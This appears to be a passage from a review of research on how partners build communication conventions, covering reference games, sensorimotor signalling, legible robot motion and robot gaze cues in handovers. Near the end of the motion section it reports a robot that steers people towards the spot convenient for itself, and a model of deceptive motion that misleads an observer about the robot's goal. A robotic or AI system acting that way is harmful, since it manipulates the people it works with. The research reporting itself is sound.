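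Ten pairs of players could communicate only with a stylus and a pad that distorted what they drew. Sideways movements appeared on both screens, but the trace drifted downwards at a constant speed and soon faded, so letters and most pictures were useless. Nine pairs reached the target score within three hours, after 76 minutes on average. Eight of those nine pairs later played for five minutes without the pad and five minutes with it. On average, they lost 16.5 points without it and gained 22.5 with it.

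Six pairs took a route that Galantucci calls "learning by using". A player saw an unfamiliar sign, wandered into another room and happened to find her partner there. She then tried the sign herself to see whether he would come to that room. Five of these pairs succeeded after 80 to 160 minutes, though one needed repeated prompting from the experimenter. The sixth never did, because one player used the same sign for where he was and where he was going, and did not notice the ambiguity.

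The other four pairs stopped playing for points and toured the rooms together, giving each room a sign. One player might draw a sign while bumping his figure against the icon on the floor to show his partner what it referred to. These pairs needed only 15 to 48 minutes. Players chose their own method, so the faster pairs may have been better at the game. Still, the difference is large, and the naming tour relies on the kind of inference from common ground that urn learners can't make.

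The signs varied widely. Some pairs numbered the rooms, some imitated the icons, and some drew a line at a position matching the room's place on the map. Two pairs began with almost the same numbering system but developed it in quite different ways when Galantucci gave them larger maps.

### Descriptions that get shorter

Partners who already share a language also develop conventions. In a repeated reference game, one person describes a set of abstract figures so that a partner can pick out each one, and they go through the same figures several times. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, used this game to study how two people settle on a description. The speaker offers a phrase, and the partner accepts it or the two repair, expand or replace it until both are satisfied. They try to keep their joint effort low, so ideally the speaker offers a simple phrase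 and the partner lets the conversation move on.

*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) gives the example of a pair who took 54 words and six turns to identify a figure on the first trial. By the third trial they needed 11 words and two turns, and by the sixth only four words. When a newcomer replaced the listener after six rounds, speakers went back to longer descriptions and then shortened them again.

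Simple reinforcement does not easily explain why descriptions get shorter with repeated use. If a long description succeeds, the urn rule makes that same description more likely next time, not a shorter one. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, point out that some simulations get around this by having speakers drop words at random. But people who repeatedly described the same figures for an imaginary later partner did not shorten their descriptions, and some lengthened them. In other experiments, listeners could not speak, and speakers learned only whether the listener had chosen correctly. These speakers shortened their descriptions when the listener was doing well and kept them long when the listener made repeated mistakes.

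### Speech and gesture in building

Something similar happens when people build things together. Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, first had pairs build towers on a screen from typed instructions. In the 49 pairs they analysed, instructors shifted from describing each block to naming whole shapes, such as "upside down U". Mentions of individual blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per trial, while the overlap between the finished towers and the targets rose from 0.88 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different pairs' vocabularies also drifted apart, as expected if each pair was forming its own conventions. The analysis excluded 24 other pairs, who had built too inaccurately or reported being confused or not fluent in English. The results therefore show how pairs who can do the task improve, but are weaker evidence of how often pairs fail.

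A further 20 pairs built with real Lego blocks. The instructor and builder sat in separate rooms wearing augmented-reality headsets. The instructor recorded speech and hand movements, and the builder replayed them with virtual hands laid over the real table. The pairs built each of three towers four times, in a new position and orientation each time. The success rate rose from 74 per cent in the first repetition to 98 per cent in the fourth.

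In the first repetition, instructors typically described the blocks one at a time and named the tower only near the end. In later repetitions, they gave the name early. Of the 20 builders, 19 began by placing blocks one by one on the grid, but by the fourth repetition 11 were assembling the whole tower before putting it in place.

Instructors used gestures differently as the names became familiar. In the first repetition, instructors who referred to a whole tower often didn't say where it went, and they gave its position in both speech and gesture only 26 per cent of the time. By the fourth, they used both much more often. The name conveyed what stayed the same across trials, and instructors put the extra emphasis on the tower's position, which changed. For the position of single blocks, eight instructors moved towards vague words such as "here" with a gesture, while four stopped gesturing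 and relied on words.

Few of these conventions started from nothing. Two of the towers looked like the letters C and L, and instructors used those letters as names. The third had no obvious name, and people called it "T", "cross" or occasionally "tree". Describing it took more words at first, though the gap narrowed. The instructor saw only a photograph after each building step, so the experiment leaves out the moment-to-moment adjustments two people make when they handle the same object.

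### Learning a partner, then a population

Hawkins and colleagues explain shortening by treating meaning as something that each person has to infer about the other. A speaker is uncertain what words mean to this particular partner, and weighs the risk of confusion against the effort of speaking. If the partner's vocabulary is *φ*, the value of saying *u* to pick out an object *o* is

*U*(*u*; *o*, *φ*) = (1 − *w*) log *L*(*o* | *u*, *φ*) − *w* *c*(*u*),

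where *L* is the probability that a listener with that vocabulary would choose *o*, *c*(*u*) is the cost of the utterance and *w* is the weight that the speaker puts on saving effort. Since the speaker doesn't know *φ*, she averages this value over the vocabularies her partner might have.

Suppose Ana wants Ben to choose a particular one of two figures. She thinks "skater" and "dancer" each have a 55 per cent chance of meaning the correct figure to him and a 45 per cent chance of meaning the other. If she uses one word, she has a 45 per cent chance of misleading him. If she uses both, there is about a 30 per cent chance (0.55²) that both mean the correct figure to him and about a 20 per cent chance (0.45²) that both mean the wrong one. Otherwise the words conflict, and Ben is no worse off than if she had said nothing. The second word is worth the effort because it cuts the risk of misleading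 him by more than half. Each time Ben chooses correctly, Ana becomes more confident of both words, until she needs only one.

The model also has a level above the individual partner. Ana has beliefs about how people in general use words, written *Θ*, and these shape what she expects from partner *k*. After seeing how that partner behaves, *D*ₖ, she updates both:

*P*(*φ*ₖ, *Θ* | *D*ₖ) ∝ *P*(*D*ₖ | *φ*ₖ) *P*(*φ*ₖ | *Θ*) *P*(*Θ*).

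One partner who understands "skater" could be a special case, so Ana should be cautious about assuming that the next one will understand it. If several partners use the word in the same way, she should start to expect strangers to use it that way too.

Hawkins and colleagues studied 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played a reference game with the other three members of the group in turn, using the same four figures. Descriptions became shorter as a pair played together and longer again at each change of partner, but the opening description for each new partner was shorter than for the one before. Speakers therefore distinguished between partners but also kept something from earlier games. Practice at describing the figures could account for the shorter openings. But members of a group came to use the same words even when they weren't paired with each other, and different groups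 settled on different words, so people were probably also carrying conventions from one partner to the next.

The task affected which conventions formed. In another experiment, 127 pairs gave meanings to made-up words. Pairs who always had to tell very similar objects apart kept a larger vocabulary, while pairs who needed only coarser distinctions came to use fewer words.

### When the partner is a new kind of agent

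These experiments used only human partners, but the model has clear implications for machines. Hawkins and colleagues argue that expectations should depend on who the partner is, just as a doctor expects a medical term to be familiar to a new colleague but not to a new patient. A person who meets an unfamiliar kind of robot should therefore begin with fuller, more explicit signals, because experience with people is a less reliable guide. She should then shorten them as that robot shows it has understood. If it gives no sign of understanding, she has nothing to learn from, so her signals should stay long.

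What a person carries over from one robot to a second should depend on how similar she thinks robots are. If she thinks each one is different, she should be cautious. If she knows that every robot in the building runs the same software, she may learn almost as much from one as from ten. A person who wrongly assumes that two robots are alike will shorten her signals too soon. A software update can cause the same problem with a single robot, since it may change what the robot understands without changing how it looks. The model can give more weight to recent behaviour to allow for partners who change, but the person would learn of a change only through failures or a warning.

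### What each account explains

Simple reinforcement shows that a working code can arise even when neither partner knows what the other is thinking. It also explains why one pair's code can differ from another's just because of an early accident. But it is slow. With two doors, urn learners still go wrong 44 per cent of the time after two lucky successes that support each other. Reinforcement also can't explain how senders in the banana game reversed the meaning of a token the first time they needed to, and it doesn't naturally explain why speakers lengthen their descriptions for a newcomer.

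The inferential account explains these findings well, whether people reason by virtual bargaining or in some simpler way. On its own, though, it explains little about what happens when two codes are equally natural, or how a signal that once took thought becomes quick and routine. Feedback also seems to help people who can reason, as it probably did in the banana game.

The two processes often depend on each other. In the game with coloured squares, repetition produced the default colour, and partners then relied on it to interpret a strange movement. Maeda and colleagues combine the two processes in a computational model. An instructor and a builder start with 120 equally likely ways of matching five signals to five structures. Each chooses or interprets a message by reasoning about the other, then updates those probabilities after a success. Instructions grew shorter in the simulations,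 as they had in both experiments. The model also reproduced the split between people who came to prefer gestures and people who preferred words, but this is weaker support because the researchers had fitted the model to the same data.

A machine also doesn't have to reason about minds as people do to overcome the limits of the urn model. Hawkins and colleagues trace those limits to the rule that ties each action directly to its past rewards, and note that more sophisticated reinforcement learning can separate what a partner probably means from the choice of what to do. A robot with such a model could use one failure to revise its view of several signals, whereas an urn learner would discover each mistake separately. This matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. Galantucci's players could lose round after round and keep experimenting, but two people carrying a heavy table need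 a signal that works after very few attempts.

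## How can an ordinary movement also be a signal?

Two people carrying a heavy table can often communicate through movements they have to make anyway, without needing a new code. Ana might turn the table towards the garden door a little earlier and more sharply than she needs to, so that Ben can tell where they are going. Altering a practical movement so that it also informs a partner is called sensorimotor communication. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) gives the example of a volleyball player who exaggerates a pass so that her teammates can see whether it is going left or right. The same method can mislead an opponent, as when a footballer feints.

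Ben learns something from any push he feels through the table, so it can be hard to tell a signal from a cue. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues, in *The body talks*, count a push as communication only if Ana shapes it to inform him. People rocking in chairs side by side often fall into the same rhythm without meaning to or noticing, which wouldn't count as communication. The review finds that most experiments do not clearly separate signals from cues. One way to do so is to test whether people exaggerate their movements more when their partner needs the information, and stop when he doesn't.

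### What an exaggeration costs and buys

Pezzulo and colleagues assume that partners try to make the joint task succeed, even if one of them has to move less efficiently. An exaggerated movement takes effort and may miss its target, so the actor has to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit to her partner.

In their model, each action has a range of ordinary movements that would achieve it. To signal, the actor favours movements in that range that are unlikely to belong to a competing action. She chooses how strongly to do this by minimising a function that balances departure from her ordinary movements against the benefit of helping her partner recognise the goal. The departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her signalling movements and her ordinary ones, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The benefit depends on *P*(goal | movement), her estimate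 of how likely her partner is to recognise the goal. An S-shaped function compares this estimate with a threshold, so extra certainty adds little benefit once he is already likely to recognise the goal.

In a simplified example, Ana and Ben have to grasp a bottle together, both at the top or both at the bottom, and only Ana knows which. Halfway through an ordinary reach, her hand averages 1 cm above a certain line if she is going for the top and 1 cm below it if she is going for the bottom, with a standard deviation of 2 cm in both cases. If she raises the whole movement by *d* cm without changing how much it varies, the divergence is *d*²/8. The table shows what Ben should believe when he sees her hand at its average height.

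| Extra height | Cost (divergence) | Ben's probability for the top, if undecided before | Ben's probability for the top, if 98% sure before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 62% | 98.8% |
| 2 cm | 0.5 | 82% | 99.5% |
| 4 cm | 2 | 92% | 99.8% |

Exaggerating her reach by 2 cm takes Ana little effort and makes Ben much more certain if he is undecided. Another 2 cm takes three times as much effort and adds half as much certainty. If Ben is already 98 per cent sure, even the first 2 cm add less than one percentage point, so Ana should reach normally.

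Pezzulo and colleagues compared their model with data from an experiment in which pairs of people grasped a bottle-like object. When only the leader knew the target, leaders raised their path when reaching for the top and lowered it when reaching for the bottom. The model fitted their movements best when the amount of signalling changed during the reach. Leaders may have stopped exaggerating when they saw that the follower had understood, but they also had to straighten their path to grasp the bottle accurately. The data don't show which mattered more.

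### Does it need a convention?

Drivers could reverse the code for turn signals if everyone switched, but Ana could not so easily lower her hand to signal that she is reaching for the top of the bottle. Ben understands a raised hand because he knows how people reach, and a high path is a poor way to get to the bottom. Ana's signal therefore fails Lewis's condition for a convention, which is that some other regularity would also have worked. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that sensorimotor communication needs no prior convention or code and can arise between people who have never met.

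This seems right about the link between the movement and the goal. But the partners still need similar expectations about what an ordinary movement looks like, and in the 2013 model those shared expectations are an assumption. A person and a robot can't take them for granted the way two people with similar bodies usually can.

The movement doesn't have to be ostensive either. Ben can use the height of Ana's hand without realising that she raised it for him. If her hand departs far enough from the path he expects, though, he may see that the detour has no practical point and conclude that she is telling him something, as observers did with the winding paths in the experiments by Royka and colleagues.

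### Leading without an agreed signal

A computer model shows how leaders and followers can coordinate through movement alone. In *Interactive Inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) simulated two agents who start on opposite sides of a small maze and succeed only if both go to the same button, red or blue. Each agent can take three moves through the centre, which reveals its choice only on the last move, or five moves around the edge, which reveals its choice early.

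The agents choose their routes by active inference, favouring plans that they expect to bring about their preferred outcome and reduce their uncertainty. An agent that knows the correct colour is red is still uncertain about the joint goal, because it doesn't know whether its partner will go to red or blue. It can reduce this uncertainty by informing its partner, which gives it a reason to take the long route even without a separate rule for signalling.

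In 100 repeated simulations, leaders who knew the colour usually took the long route at first. By about the tenth trial, the followers were more certain and the leaders took the short route more often than the long one. When Maisto and colleagues removed the part of the calculation that rewards reducing uncertainty, leaders took the long route less often and the pairs improved more slowly. People behaved similarly in an earlier experiment with the same maze, where they were likely to take the short route only when the follower was almost certain. This supports the prediction that people stop signalling when their partner no longer needs it, and it would be hard to explain if the longer path were only a by-product of acting together.

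A leader can also emerge when neither agent knows the colour. If one agent happened to move towards a button, the other could follow, and the pair then tended to stick with that colour. If the researchers suddenly changed one agent's mind, the pair usually needed one or a few trials to agree again. Pairs did much worse when the agents could not infer a goal from each other's position, even though they still learned at the end of each trial whether they had succeeded.

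The agents had no agreed signal, but they shared a way of interpreting movement. Maisto and colleagues gave both agents the assumption that an agent closer to a button is more likely to be heading for it, and told each exactly what the other had done. A robot working with a person has neither this shared assumption nor exact knowledge of what the person has done.

### Legible and predictable movement

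Roboticists have used similar ideas to plan how a robot should move in front of people. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that engineers had often treated as one. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define them as follows:

- Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect if she knew the goal.
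- Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently.

Handwriting shows the difference. People expect a diary to be in its owner's usual scrawl, which may be hard for anyone else to read.

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. They measure efficiency with a cost function *C*, which might, for example, increase with the distance travelled. The most predictable path to a known goal has the lowest cost, and a path's predictability score is exp(−*C*).

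To work out an unknown goal, the observer considers the path from the start *S* to the hand's current position *Q*. Let *V*(*Q*, *G*) be the cost of the best path from *Q* to a possible goal *G*. Then

*P*(*G* | *S*→*Q*) ∝ *P*(*G*) exp[*V*(*S*, *G*) − *C*(*S*→*Q*) − *V*(*Q*, *G*)].

An observer can judge how likely a goal is by comparing the best route to it from the start with the best route that includes the robot's movement so far. The goal becomes less likely if that movement would be a wasteful way to reach it.

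### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, but the observer at first has no idea which cup is the goal. Path length is counted in units of 5 cm. The cups are equally far from the start, and the path so far has the same length whichever cup is the goal, so only the remaining distances affect the observer's guess.

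When the hand has moved 20 cm forward on the direct path, it is 20.6 cm from the right-hand cup and 25 cm from the left-hand one. The difference is 4.4 cm, or 0.88 units. The odds on the right-hand cup are therefore exp(0.88), or about 2.4 to 1, so the observer should be 71 per cent sure that the hand is heading for it.

A path that curves to the right puts the hand 15 cm to the right of centre at that point. The hand is still 20.6 cm from the right-hand cup but now 32 cm from the left-hand one. This gives odds of nearly 10 to 1 in favour of the right-hand cup, so the observer should be 91 per cent sure.

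| Distance forward | Direct path: hand's position | Direct path: probability of right-hand cup | Curved path: hand's position | Curved path: probability of right-hand cup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 cm | centre | 50% | centre | 50% |
| 10 cm | 2.5 cm right | 58% | 10 cm right | 77% |
| 20 cm | 5 cm right | 71% | 15 cm right | 91% |
| 30 cm | 7.5 cm right | 88% | 15 cm right | 96% |
| 40 cm | 10 cm right | 98% | 10 cm right | 98% |

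The curved path helps most near the start, when the observer has the most time to use the information. Dragan and Srinivasa measure legibility by averaging the probability of the correct goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. If the table's five rows have weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the direct path scores 0.60 and the curved one 0.71. But the curved path is about 13 per cent longer than the direct one if the hand moves in straight lines between the points in the table.

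When the cups are closer together, the direct path is more ambiguous and the robot has to exaggerate its movement more. If there is a third cup between them, the most legible path to it is straight, because veering to either side would suggest one of the others.

### When observers expect something else

The formula has no built-in limit on exaggeration. If the hand swung a metre to the right while moving 20 cm forward, the observer in the example should be 98 per cent sure that it was going for the right-hand cup, but a real observer would probably wonder whether the robot was broken. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore let the robot improve legibility only within a "trust region", where the cost of its path stays below a limit. They report that legibility increased significantly for novice users within this region. Beyond it, the movement became confusing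 and users were less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

Another early experiment tested whether legible and predictable paths differ for observers. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. Their scores, which rewarded early correct answers, averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, a small but significant difference. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

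Others rated how well the movement matched what they had expected. The path designed to be predictable scored higher for the dot, but not for HERB. The researchers report that it also scored higher for the person, although the *p*-value they print, 0.28, is not significant. They then asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, and each imagined a different path for a different reason. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. An engineer can therefore calculate the most legible path correctly and still confuse people, if the cost function doesn't describe what they expect from that robot.

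A path that suits one observer may mislead another. Suppose the robot is reaching for the middle of three cups. Ana is unsure whether its target is the left or the middle cup, while Ben is unsure whether it is the middle or the right one. Leaning to the right would help Ana rule out the left cup, but it would lead Ben to expect the right one. A sideways detour that is obvious from the front may also be hard to notice from the side.

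Despite these limits, the first results from physical collaboration, reported in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), suggested that predictable and legible motion improved task performance and made people trust the robot more. In recent experiments, researchers have looked more closely at which intention the robot should show.

### Passing in a hallway

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway mainly needs to know which side it will pass on. In Goyal and colleagues' hallway experiments, the robot always moved in the opposite direction to the person, so its destination was already obvious. Motion that emphasised the destination was the same as efficient motion and did not show the person which side the robot would take.

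For each encounter, the researchers calculated the time from when the person and the robot settled into paths that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart to when they were closest. A longer time means that they resolved the conflict earlier. After the main experiment, the researchers tested three of the robot's five behaviours on another 45 people, who listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked.

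| What the robot did | Attentive walkers | Distracted walkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforced the side on which the two were already tending to pass | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Showed a side, chosen to avoid the one the person seemed likely to take | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| Showed a side chosen at random beforehand | 1.22 s | not tested |
| Only avoided collisions | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |
| Showed its destination | 0.08 s | not tested |

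When the robot showed which side it would take, it and the person had about a second more to pass comfortably. Habit can't explain the whole benefit. Across the experiment, the two passed on the customary side in 69 per cent of encounters. When the robot chose its side at random, they did so in only about half, yet people still resolved the conflict earlier than with the robot that only avoided collisions.

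Distracted walkers also did better when the robot showed a side. Their times are longer in every row, but they walked more slowly, so the longer times don't mean that distraction helped. Goyal and colleagues had expected legible motion to especially help distracted people, but found no evidence that distraction changed its effect. Distracted people also rated the three behaviours about equally, even though they resolved conflicts earlier with two of them. They may have responded to the robot's movement without paying much attention to it.

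The researchers added the timing measure after the experiment. When they asked attentive walkers directly whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, the answers did not differ significantly between the five behaviours. The robot also moved at only 0.33 metres per second and met one person at a time, so the results don't show how it should signal to a crowd in which people want to pass on different sides.

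### Movement compared with words and lights

A robot could also just say where it is going. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of announcing a movement on Spot, a four-legged robot. Each of 210 people watched ten short videos and predicted what the robot would do next, choosing from options such as "turn left" and "let the pedestrian go ahead".

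| Signal | Correct predictions (approximate) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Body movement tripled the share of correct predictions, and text doubled that share again. Adding a second signal that agreed with an explicit one did not improve accuracy. Body movement made people slightly less confident than no signal did (4.2 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale). Differences in trust were not significant.

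The comparison gives words an advantage, because a robot that displays "turning left" has practically given viewers the answer, and people watching a video don't have to read it from behind or listen over traffic. The body movements included leaning into a turn and bowing to let someone pass, though bowing is closer to a gesture than to an altered practical movement. Cohen and colleagues kept the robot's path the same within each situation and did not optimise its movements for legibility. We can therefore learn little from their results about how well a carefully planned path would compete with text, but the results suggest that a robot with a definite message should use words when people can see or hear them.

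### Showing what the robot has understood

Movement is a particularly convenient signal when the person is already watching the robot's arm. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot guesses which object she wants and helps her reach it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, she can't tell from an efficient movement which one the robot has guessed. She may then keep steering when she could let go, or notice a wrong guess too late.

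Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, had the robot show its guess by how it moved. At each moment, it scores a possible action *a* by

*L*(*a*) = log *P*(*a* | guessed goal) − log *P*(*a* | most easily confused alternative),

where *P* is how likely a user with that goal would be to make the movement herself. The robot then chooses the action with the highest total of *λL*(*a*) and a score for getting close to the guessed goal. A larger *λ* makes it put more weight on being clear. This is the same kind of comparison as in the two-cup example, but the robot makes it step by step, so it can respond when the user changes direction. It also takes more control when it is confident and close to the goal.

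Twenty people tried the method in a simulation that paused halfway so they could say what they thought the robot had understood. With ordinary assistance, they named the robot's guess correctly in 54 per cent of trials, barely better than chance with two objects. This rose to 96 per cent at a medium setting of *λ* and 99 per cent at a high one. Both settings raised ratings of collaboration from 4.25 out of 10 to about 7, but some participants found the high one too assertive.

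Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible assistance, they steered 27 per cent less and rated the robot's behaviour more intuitive, at 8.25 out of 10 instead of 5.08. But the task took 12 per cent longer, an average of 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Legible assistance therefore probably suits people who find the joystick tiring better than people in a hurry.

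The robot's guess can also be wrong. Legible movement should help the user notice this sooner, but the robot takes more control when it is confident, so she may have to work harder to correct it. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot was confident but wrong. They also used only two objects, and a crowded table would make it harder to find a movement that points to just one.

### Changing a partner's mind

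A robot can also use its movement to persuade. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, asked 30 people to carry an object to one of four places, where a robot would meet them and take it. In one condition, the robot predicted where the person was going. If that wasn't the place nearest the robot, it headed for a point between the two places to try to draw the person towards the one nearest it. If the person still kept to a different course, the robot could slow down and ask them to choose.

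In 54 per cent of the trials that ended at the two places nearer the robot, people had first headed elsewhere and then changed course without the robot saying anything. In another 30 per cent the robot gave way and went to the person's predicted goal, and in 16 per cent it asked. These figures come only from the condition in which the robot tried to steer people, so they don't show how many would have changed course anyway. But people said this robot influenced their decisions more than the two that only followed or anticipated them.

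They also thought it contributed more to a fluent handover, even though the trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average. The robot was steering people towards the place most convenient for it, which may not have been the most convenient for them or for the pair. The delay suggests that in this task persuading people took more time than it saved.

Dragan used the same mathematics to extend the legibility model to deceptive motion. In the two-cup example, a robot reaching for the right-hand cup could start by leaning left, which would make the observer think the left-hand cup more likely. This would mislead her because she expects the robot to move efficiently towards its goal, the same expectation that makes honest exaggeration work.

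## Do a machine's gaze, pauses and other small cues make shared work smoother?

A robot can also inform its partner through movements that don't physically advance the task, such as turning its head, or through timing, such as letting go of a bottle a moment late. These cues might draw the partner's attention to an object or place, help her time her next move, or show her that the robot has detected her.

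Researchers measure attention by how soon a person looks at the right object, or how quickly she reacts to something that appears there. They measure timing by when she starts to move relative to the robot's actions. They judge whether she feels noticed from her ratings and from bodily reactions such as sweating and smiling. A cue can improve one of these measures without affecting the others. For instance, a person may look at a tool slightly sooner without finishing the job any earlier.

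### Passing a bottle

A robot can use such cues at several points in a handover. Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Object Handovers* that a handover begins well before both partners are touching the object, because they first have to agree on what to pass, when and where. Suppose a robot is passing Ana a bottle of water. The first four steps follow those of the robot in *Meet Me where I'm Gazing* (Moon, Zheng and colleagues, 2014).

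1. The robot grips a bottle on the table beside it and moves it round in front of its own body. Its head follows its hand, so Ana can see what it is fetching.
2. The arm starts to stretch towards her. The head turns from the bottle to the empty spot where the handover will happen, so Ana can learn where to reach before the bottle gets there.
3. Two seconds after the robot gripped the bottle, the arm stops. The robot may also look up at Ana's face, which could suggest that it is her turn.
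4. Ana takes hold and lifts. Sensors in the robot's fingertips register how much of the weight it is still carrying, and it loosens its grip in proportion. Ana feels the bottle come free and knows that she has it.
5. If the robot holds on for longer than she expects, she has a reason to look up and find out why.

### Reaching sooner

In *I reach faster when I see you look*, Boucher, Pattacini and colleagues (2012) tested whether gaze could help someone start moving before her partner had finished speaking. Two players sat on opposite sides of a table with nine lettered cubes. Only one player, the informer, could see the letters, and only the other, the mover, could move the cubes. The mover asked for a letter, and the informer found the cube and said where it was. The informer was already looking at the cube when she began to speak, so a mover who watched her eyes could start early. The researchers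 timed the mover from the end of the informer's sentence, so an early start gave a negative reaction time.

In half of the rounds between people, one player wore sunglasses that hid her eyes. The researchers then gave the informer's role to iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. It either moved its eyes and head normally, wore sunglasses or kept its head still. Gaze significantly shortened people's response times with the robot too.

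Moon and colleagues filmed 120 handovers between people. In 68 per cent, the giver looked at the spot where the handover would happen and never made eye contact. In another 13 per cent, the giver also looked up at the receiver near the end. The researchers then programmed a robot to copy each of these patterns, or to keep looking at the ground, and analysed the first handover it made to each of 96 people.

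| Where the robot looked | When people reached, on average |
| --- | --- |
| At the ground | 2.54 s |
| At the handover spot | 1.91 s |
| At the handover spot, then at the person's face | 2.26 s |

The robot's arm stopped at 2.02 seconds. People typically began reaching just before then if the robot had looked at the handover spot, and half a second after the arm stopped if it had looked at the ground. When the robot looked at the handover spot and also looked up, the average start time did not differ significantly from either of the others. Moon and colleagues suspect that some people started to reach, met the robot's eyes and paused.

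Someone who reaches early may get to the bottle before the robot is ready to let go, pull hard and drop it. People also reached sooner on their second handover, so practice may teach them much of what they first learn from the robot's gaze.

Gaze can speed up a search as well. Morillo-Mendez, Schrooten and Mozos (2021), in *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot*, analysed data from 276 people who made sandwiches on a website. In a video, Pepper, a humanoid robot, named each ingredient for them to click on. They took 2.59 seconds on average when Pepper faced the camera throughout and 2.18 seconds when it turned its head towards the ingredient. People over 64 benefited about as much as younger adults. However, the younger group had an average age of 53, so the comparison provides little evidence about people in their twenties.

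### Holding on a second longer

A person taking an object from a robot tends to watch the robot's hand and can easily miss what its head is doing. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication*, Admoni, Dragan and colleagues (2014) tried to redirect people's attention by delaying the robot's release of the object. Their robot, HERB, passed coloured blocks to 32 people, who sorted them into a yellow box and a blue box however they liked. As a person took hold of a block, HERB turned its head towards one of the boxes. It either let go at once or held on for a second, until its head had finished turning. Between people, the whole transfer takes only about half a second.

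The last block was 70 per cent one colour, and HERB always looked at the box of the other colour. Only 19 per cent of people followed this odd suggestion when HERB let go of the block at once, but 63 per cent did when it delayed letting go. With the delay, 75 per cent of people realised that HERB was making suggestions, compared with 38 per cent without it.

Noticing doesn't explain the whole effect. Among the people who understood the suggestion, two of six followed it without the delay and ten of twelve followed it with the delay, though these groups are tiny. Admoni and colleagues suggest that the delay may have seemed purposeful and so made HERB seem more like an agent with intentions. A few people instead concentrated harder on pulling the block free.

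There was no correct way to sort the blocks, so the experiment shows that people complied but not whether they worked better. A pause that makes people more likely to follow a bad suggestion could be a serious drawback in a factory.

A pause can also mislead when the robot isn't signalling anything. In *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking*, Stedtler, Fantasia and colleagues (2025) found that delaying a robot's movements changed how long people watched its hand. On average, people watched it for 29 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. The researchers note that delays can make a robot seem less competent, but also more engaging and easier to relate to.

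### Eye contact before a glance

Eye contact could be an ostensive cue, showing a person that the robot's next glance is meant for her. In *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing*, Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues (2018) placed the robot iCub between two screens. It looked either into the participant's eyes or down at the table, then turned its head towards one of the screens. A letter appeared on one of the two screens, and the participant had to identify it.

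In the first experiment, only half the letters appeared where the robot was looking, so its gaze did not help people predict the side. After eye contact, people still responded 29.5 milliseconds faster to letters that appeared where the robot was looking. Without eye contact, the difference was only 6.2 milliseconds, which was not significant.

In a second experiment, the robot looked at the wrong screen three times out of four, and the letter appeared sooner after the robot turned its head. People showed no sign of following its gaze after eye contact, but followed it slightly without eye contact, with an effect of 9.2 milliseconds on their response time. Eye contact may therefore lead people to evaluate the glance, using it when it does no harm and suppressing it when it usually misleads them. The result doesn't fit the simpler explanation that eye contact only makes a glance harder to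 resist. The effects on the time taken to press a button are a few hundredths of a second, far less than the 0.6 seconds that gaze saved in Moon's handovers.

HERB's eye contact had no clear effect on whether people followed its suggestions. In half the sessions, the robot looked at the person's face before making its suggestion. In the others, it moved its head just as much without looking at them. The difference in compliance was not significant, but an experiment with 32 people could have missed a modest effect. HERB's head was also a flat platform with cameras, so people may not have felt that it was looking at them.

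The meaning of eye contact depends on where a partner looks before and after it. Neuroscience News' *How Eye Contact Builds Connection* describes an experiment in which the most effective sequence for showing that a partner wanted help was looking at an object, making eye contact and looking back at the object. This worked the same way for human and robot partners.

Eye contact can also slow people down. In a competitive game, a person and the robot iCub drove simulated cars towards each other, and each had to decide whether to give way. Neuroscience News' *When Humans Play in Competition With a Humanoid Robot* reports that people took longer to respond when the robot looked them in the eye.

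### When people rely on a robot's gaze

More recent experiments suggest that people follow a robot's gaze selectively. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026), 49 people put coloured cubes into a container on the left or right. The correct side depended on which of two bars on a screen contained more of the cube's colour. Before each choice, the robot iCub looked towards one side. It looked towards the correct side 80 per cent of the time for one group and half the time for the other.

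When the bars were easy to tell apart, people made few mistakes and the robot's gaze made no difference. The table shows the error rates when the bars were hard to tell apart. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by how often the robot was right, assuming it was right equally often on hard and easy trials.

| How often the robot was right | Errors when it looked at the correct side | Errors when it looked at the wrong side | Overall |
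| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 16% | 31% | 19% |
| 50% | 20% | 22% | 21% |

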